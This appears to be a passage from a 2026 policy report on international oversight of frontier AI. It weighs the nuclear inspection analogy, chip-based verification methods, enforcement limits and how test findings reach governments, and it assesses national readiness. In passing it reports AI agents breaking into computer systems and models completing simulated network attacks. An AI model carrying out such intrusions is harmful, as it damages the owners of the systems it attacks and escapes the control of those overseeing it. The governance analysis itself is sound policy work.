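The comparison with nuclear technology works best for physical inputs. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are expensive, difficult to make and come from few suppliers. AI and nuclear technology both have valuable peaceful uses, so most countries would reject a simple ban. Under the nuclear system, countries give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The leaders who signed the September call wanted stronger oversight that would not make access to AI's benefits more unequal, which points towards a similar exchange.

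Inspection works less well once a model exists. Plutonium has to be moved physically, but a thief can copy a trained model in hours, and an open-weight developer releases it deliberately. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the problem before or during training. For theft, good security at the developer matters more than any later inspection.

The computing power needed for a given ability also keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945. An inspectorate that watched only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss more of the runs that matter each year. If it lowered the limit, it would have to inspect more companies, most of them harmless.

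The comparison also makes nuclear inspection look more complete than it is. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) do not have to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection, and each chooses which civilian facilities to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, because the leading developers are there. It would therefore need the strongest powers to accept the kind of inspection that the IAEA mostly requires of other states.

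A closer precedent may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch the gates of one of its missile factories for years. Rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive inspection if each gets to inspect the other. But counting missiles that leave a factory is much simpler than finding out what a data centre has computed.

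### What works already

Some methods could start as soon as governments agreed to use them, while others exist only as research.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Usable now, weak for small sites |
| Sales records and counts of chips | How many chips an owner has | Usable now with access, misses smuggled chips |
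| Interviews and internal records | Whether a company follows its own rules | Usable now with the company's cooperation |
| Repeat tests by outside evaluators | What a model can do at least | Usable now with access to the model |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner declared it | Technically simple, needs chips that resist tampering |
| Records signed by chips | What software a chip ran | Needs development against a determined owner |
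| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether a declared run produced a given model | Needs development for frontier models |
| Mathematical proofs that reveal no weights | Whether a developer ran an agreed calculation | Far too slow for frontier training |

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. An inspector's server sends a chip a message only that chip can answer correctly. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. This is precise enough to tell California from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A slow answer does not show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

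Recent AI chips can also sign a statement about the software they are running. Cloud customers use this feature to protect their data from the cloud company. Verification is harder, because a government that owns the chips can take them apart and has years to find a weakness. Inspectors who relied on these statements before engineers had tested the feature against that kind of attack might trust a forgery.

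Current methods give a rough picture of where the large data centres are, how many chips they hold, what the companies' own records contain and what the models can do at a minimum. They could not prove that a country had kept a promise not to train a certain kind of model. An agreement limited to things inspectors can already see, such as chip inventories or the isolation of test environments, is therefore much more practical than a general limit on AI capabilities.

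### Sovereignty and secrets

President Trump objects that international control of AI would take decisions away from national governments. The IAEA's example is somewhat reassuring because its inspectors cannot close a reactor or arrest anyone, states run its board, and a country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. An AI body could have similar limits. It is more reasonable to worry that the body's powers might grow. For example, a complete register of the world's AI chips would help anyone who later wanted to control who may use AI. Writing a narrow mandate into the body's founding treaty would reduce this danger, since members would have to agree to any extension.

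Inspections can also leak secrets. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets in a war, and training records contain the methods that companies most want to hide. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for spying, so governments have reason to distrust inspectors.

Under the "managed access" rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company under inspection may cover equipment or remove papers, as long as it shows in another way that it is complying. In AI, inspectors could work on the developer's own computers and take away only agreed results. METR's study at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine sensitive records inside a company without publishing them, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish. An international body would need to report its conclusions to member governments even when the company disliked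 them, and the company would need some protection against disclosure of the underlying details.

This would still not satisfy a military laboratory. Governments are unlikely to let foreigners examine their most secret AI work, and a civilian inspectorate could not rule out that a banned training run had moved to such a laboratory. It could at least notice if large numbers of chips disappeared from civilian sites.

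### Speed and enforcement

Building an international institution can take years. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Only in the 1970s did the agency start inspecting all the nuclear material in countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI could change radically in a tenth of that time, so a treaty with fixed thresholds might be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

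A new body could begin without a treaty, as the Financial Action Task Force did when the G7 created it at its 1989 summit. A few countries could start with common incident notices and visits to test facilities, then add chip records. If experts could update the technical limits without reopening the whole agreement, the body's rules would take longer to become outdated. But a small group without the United States and China would mostly inspect companies that are not at the frontier.

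Enforcement is the hardest problem. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The verification worked, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. When a country breaks its obligations, the IAEA can report it to the Security Council. For AI, the countries likely to be reported include the United States and China, which can each veto the Council's response.

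Supporters of verification can answer that it is worth having even when nobody can punish a violation. Each government might be willing to slow down a dangerous project if it could see its rival doing the same, and might resume if it saw that the rival was not. This would require both governments to trust the inspectors and to want restraint in the first place. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails at all, and better inspection technology would not settle that disagreement.

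## How findings pass between the layers

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, so governments depend on what existing bodies find and share. Findings can be slow to reach them. In April 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published evidence that AI models had become much better at hacking. The UN's scientific panel covered the subject in July but did not include the British results, and the declarations governments signed in the autumn dealt with testing only in general terms.

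### The bodies compared

| Body | Main source of information | Can it demand it? | Who belongs | How often it reports | What it publishes | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests | No | One government | Irregularly | Results for some named models | British policy, developers' safeguards |
| The Network | Members' joint tests | No | Nine countries and the EU | Three exercises since 2024 | Testing methods | How members test |
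| International AI Safety Report | Published research | No | Independent writers, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Everything | None directly |
| UN Panel | Published research | No | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Yearly, with briefs | Everything | Talks at the Global Dialogue |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies' answers | No | Companies in eligible countries | Yearly for each company | All the answers | None directly |
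| EU AI Office | Companies' reports | Yes | The EU | On release, at least every six months and after incidents | Very little | Whether to restrict or recall a model |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No | Six companies | When a member chooses | General summaries | Members' own safeguards |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | No | Two governments | No fixed schedule | Nothing so far | Response to a crisis |

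Of the bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office can demand information or order a company to act on the Office's findings. The others depend on governments or companies choosing to act on theirs.

The bodies differ most in how much they know and how many countries they can tell, and those that serve more countries tend to have less private information. The AI Office receives unredacted reports but has to keep them confidential. The UN Panel can address all 193 member states, but the information it gives them is mostly public already.

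### One finding, from test to declaration

The rise in hacking ability is a useful case because most of the dates are public.

| Date in 2026 | Hand-off | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes its own results for Claude Mythos Preview | |
| By 30 April | The UK institute publishes its tests of the model | Up to 23 |
| 1 July | The UN Panel describes the model's abilities in its Preliminary Report | 62 to 85 |
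| 6 July | The Panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue | 5 |
| By 21 September | Leaders of about 20 countries call for control of frontier AI | Up to 77 |
| 9 November | Governments and companies agree the Paris Declaration | At least 49 |

About seven months (216 days) passed between the first publication and the Paris Declaration. In February, the UK institute had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have nearly tripled over those seven months.

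The International AI Safety Report is not in the table because its 2026 edition came out on 3 February, before the finding. If the next edition also appears on 3 February, it will come 302 days after Anthropic's publication.

The last two steps are the loosest, and there is no public evidence that the leaders relied on the Panel's report. The break-ins by AI agents probably influenced them more, and public scandals seem to reach diplomats faster than test results do. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes those break-ins and growing calls for a slowdown as the background to the Security Council's meeting on 23 September. The meeting took place 64 days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face incident. In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four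 years earlier.

In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left out most of the detail that the UK institute had reported in April. The institute had said that Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and that the network had no defenders. The panel mentions neither fact. It describes old flaws that the model found in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It also gives the model's score on CyberGym as 83.1%, up from 66.6% for the previous generation of models. CyberGym is a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities.

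These results are impressive, but they measure a different ability. A minister who read only the UN report would learn that AI can find and exploit flaws in software, but not that a model had carried out a whole simulated attack by itself, or what made the conditions easy.

The Panel also made a small error in describing a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, from a baseline of 20 to 30 up to 423. The rise is at least 1,300%. The error won't lead anyone to a worse decision, but someone who worked on the tests would probably have caught it.

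By the autumn, the figures had been dropped too. The leaders' call in September mentioned a capability threshold without defining it, and the Paris Declaration promised a framework for future evaluations.

### Why a test score is hard to use

Some of the loss would have happened even with perfect communication, because there is no agreed way to turn a test score into an estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what it is.

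The UK institute's test can measure how often a model succeeds against a weakly defended network, but not how many attacks criminals will attempt or what share of their targets are that weak. Suppose that criminals use a model in 1,000 attempted attacks a year, and that it succeeds in 30% of attacks on targets as weak as the institute's simulated network and never against the others. There will be 60 successful attacks a year if 20% of targets are that weak, but only six if 2% are.

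Jackson and colleagues compare two ways to fill the gap. In scenario-based estimation, experts map the steps from a danger to the resulting harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each path is. A Bayesian network links the probabilities of such steps in a diagram, so that the chance of completing a late stage of an attack depends on the earlier ones. Analysts can update the network when a new test result or incident comes in, but it needs many probabilities that nobody has measured and that experts often estimate poorly.

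Nuclear engineers have used broadly similar methods to estimate the chance of a reactor accident since the 1970s. They can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model. So an assessment body that receives a test result often has to describe it in words.

### What the two assessment reports are based on

Both 2026 assessment reports rely mainly on published research, and the UN one makes little use of formal reports by testing institutes. Of the first 318 references in the Panel's Preliminary Report, roughly 20 are from AI developers and none are credited to a testing institute. Most are academic papers or reports by international organisations. The Panel relies heavily on two private research groups, METR and Epoch AI, for the progress of AI capabilities.

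The low number of company documents slightly understates their importance, because they matter most on the subjects closest to frontier risk. The Panel's account of Mythos relies on documents from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

The Panel does cite work by the UK institute under its researchers' names, including at least two papers they co-wrote. One is a study of political persuasion published in Science. The Panel repeats its main figures, including that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive. Another is a March 2026 paper on simulated network attacks, which the Panel cites only as an example of more realistic testing, leaving out its results. The Panel could therefore have reported the hacking results, so its choice of what to include probably mattered as much as its access.

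The International AI Safety Report also depends on companies for much of its evidence on dangerous capabilities. According to Pouget and colleagues, the 2024 interim edition had no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data. The 2026 edition also excludes confidential test results, so it can include a finding only after someone has published it.

The two reports also share material. The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report in at least six places, including for the "evidence dilemma".

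### Required, optional and missing links

Formal duties to pass on information exist mainly at the start and end of the process. In Europe, developers of the most capable models must report to the AI Office. At the UN, the resolution that created the Panel puts the Panel's annual report on the programme of every Global Dialogue, but governments don't have to respond to the findings. The next report will inform the session in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

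Other links are optional. The European Commission may investigate a model after a warning from its scientific panel, and it may share confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a suitable agreement with them. The UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, but they don't have to use the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and to accept new tasks from member states. That could help governments get answers to their own questions, as long as they ask for evidence rather than a particular conclusion.

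The biggest gap is between testing and assessment. National institutes have no mandate to send their results to the writers of either assessment report, and the writers have no mandate to use them. Even the UK institute, which provides most of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, has no such duty. There is also no set process for passing the OECD's company reports to the EU AI Office or the UN Panel, although anyone can read them online. The American and Chinese governments have not said whether they would share an alert from their incident channel with anyone else.

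### People and money in common

Where institutions have no formal links, individuals often connect them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice. He also founded Mila, which provides part of the Report's secretariat. Mila says that several others from its community contributed to the Panel's Preliminary Report.

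Several people besides Bengio connect these institutions and reports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU AI Office, co-led the governance report by Qiao and colleagues, and co-wrote the 2024 proposal by Pouget and colleagues. Malcolm Murray of the nonprofit SaferAI helped grade companies' safety frameworks, contributed to Qiao and colleagues' report and co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Liming Zhu of the Australian research agency CSIRO advised Bengio and colleagues and has written about AI verification with Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN Panel. The Panel cites their paper.

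Money and staff also connect the layers. The British government funds the UK institute, which coordinates the Network this year and, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, publishes the International AI Safety Report. A British budget cut could therefore weaken both testing and assessment. The UN Panel must disclose the donations it receives, so outsiders can check whether it comes to depend on the same sponsors.

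These connections save time. Someone who works for two bodies already knows what evidence each has and whom to call about it, while a formal agreement between the bodies could take months. The Panel probably wrote its first report faster because one of its co-chairs had just finished a report on much of the same subject.

The drawback of relying on the same small group is that if they misjudge how close AI is to some dangerous ability, the error may appear in several reports that look independent. Critics of one body will also tend to distrust the others. Personal links work only for information that people are free to repeat. If the AI Office showed Ó hÉigeartaigh a confidential report about a model, he could not use it in his other work.

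Agreements between two governments, such as the one between Britain and Canada, are better suited to sharing secret information, but each extends it to only one more government.

Pouget and colleagues suggested ways to make links between assessment bodies more durable, such as written agreements, observer seats and joint events. Giving a testing institute an observer seat at the UN Panel would be easy to try. The institute could point out missing results and correct mistakes while the Panel's members kept control of the text.

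### Measuring how ready countries are

A good hand-off is useful only if the receiving government can act on the information. Qiao and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. They used public documents to assess 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Ethiopia, as of the end of August.

Their framework has six dimensions:

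- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability for areas such as agents, open models and supply chains
- international coordination and capacity building

These dimensions contain 22 indicators, which are divided into 130 yes-or-no questions. On each indicator, a country is graded S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The grade depends on particular combinations of answers, not a total. For example, a country gets at least an A for red-teaming if its institutions have published both red-team results for specific models and tests of whole systems or agents. The researchers treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They give no overall scores and do not rank the countries.

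| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half |
| Responding to incidents | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and testing of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
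| Controls on how companies deploy AI | About a fifth |

About 16 of the 24 countries monitor AI risks reasonably well, but only about six have a stable system for reporting incidents. More than half take part in international bodies, but at most seven have stable arrangements for warning other countries. This suggests that governments find it easier to attend meetings than to exchange information between meetings. Richer countries did better overall, while the upper-middle-income and poorer groups did about equally well.

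The method has limits. An answer of "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so secret arrangements such as intelligence sharing between allies would not count. Some scores for cross-border warnings could therefore be too low. The poorer group contains just three countries: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The researchers also counted EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy.

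Company publications can also count towards a country's grade. The United States could apparently earn an A for red-teaming because its companies publish test results, even though no federal law requires testing before release. Joining the Network's exercises can help a country on several indicators at once. The assessment is therefore a better guide to which arrangements a country has than to how well its government would handle an emergency.

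The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a related criticism of readiness measures. Most count investments, training programmes and institutions, but tend to miss whether people have gained the skills to use these resources and whether conditions in the country let them do so. The Panel adds that there are more than 40 types of governance instrument, and that they rarely include any measurement of their real-world effects. A joint exercise with a realistic incident would probably reveal more about readiness than another 130 questions.

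### Many bodies or one

Researchers disagree about whether the number of separate bodies is part of the problem. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) summarises work from 2020 that found spreading AI governance across many forums has costs but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. Pouget and colleagues also favour several bodies.

Three events in 2026 give this view some support, because in each a second organisation made up for a failure or absence elsewhere. Anthropic's review missed one of its break-ins, and the company found it only while preparing material for METR. American testers got Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the UK institute didn't. The UN Panel published a brief on the summer's incidents in a year when the International AI Safety Report apparently published no updates.

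But many bodies can still cover the same things. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* also describes a 2025 study that mapped more than 100 institutions working on AI governance. They were concentrated in Europe, had no hierarchy among them and differed little in what they did. The study predates some of the most important new bodies, but its findings fit the gaps of 2026, when no body had a clear duty to collect the warning signs that OpenAI saw in late May or to make sure that OpenAI's later warning to Australia reached the right people.

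The UN Panel takes a similar view. It lists the AI summits, the Network, the Frontier Model Forum and several other venues for dialogue, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It describes a permanent UN platform as "one promising option" that would complement them. The criticism is fair, although a UN body could be expected to prefer a UN platform. More forums in Europe would also do little for the many countries that take no part in the main discussions.

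Extra institutions can make testing more reliable, but they can also stop warnings from getting through. Suppose two institutes test the same model and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they share the same flawed test, the figure could be as high as 30%. But if a warning has to pass through three organisations, each of which forwards it 80% of the time, it will arrive only about 51% of the time. So it makes sense to have several independent testers and as few intermediaries as possible between them and the people who must act.

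Merging the existing bodies would not remove every gap, because some come from definitions written before anyone had the problem in mind. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the example of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and so did not clearly cover ships without a crew. California's rules on AI incidents similarly have difficulty covering agents that break into computers without injuring anyone. A merged body could write a bad definition just as easily, and everyone would then be using it.

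A single body would also need its members to agree on what they were monitoring. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how the United States, the EU and China treat AI as a security matter and concludes that they are governing different things, even when all three talk about "AI safety". If this is right, a joint organisation could produce a text that every member signs but interprets differently. The comparison covers only those three, and smaller countries might find it easier to agree among themselves.

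Politics makes a merger even less likely. Governments that dislike an existing body often set up a rival, which political scientists call "competitive regime creation". In July, China and 28 other countries agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The United States is therefore unlikely to give up its own arrangements for a single world body, so improving the links between existing bodies is a more realistic aim.
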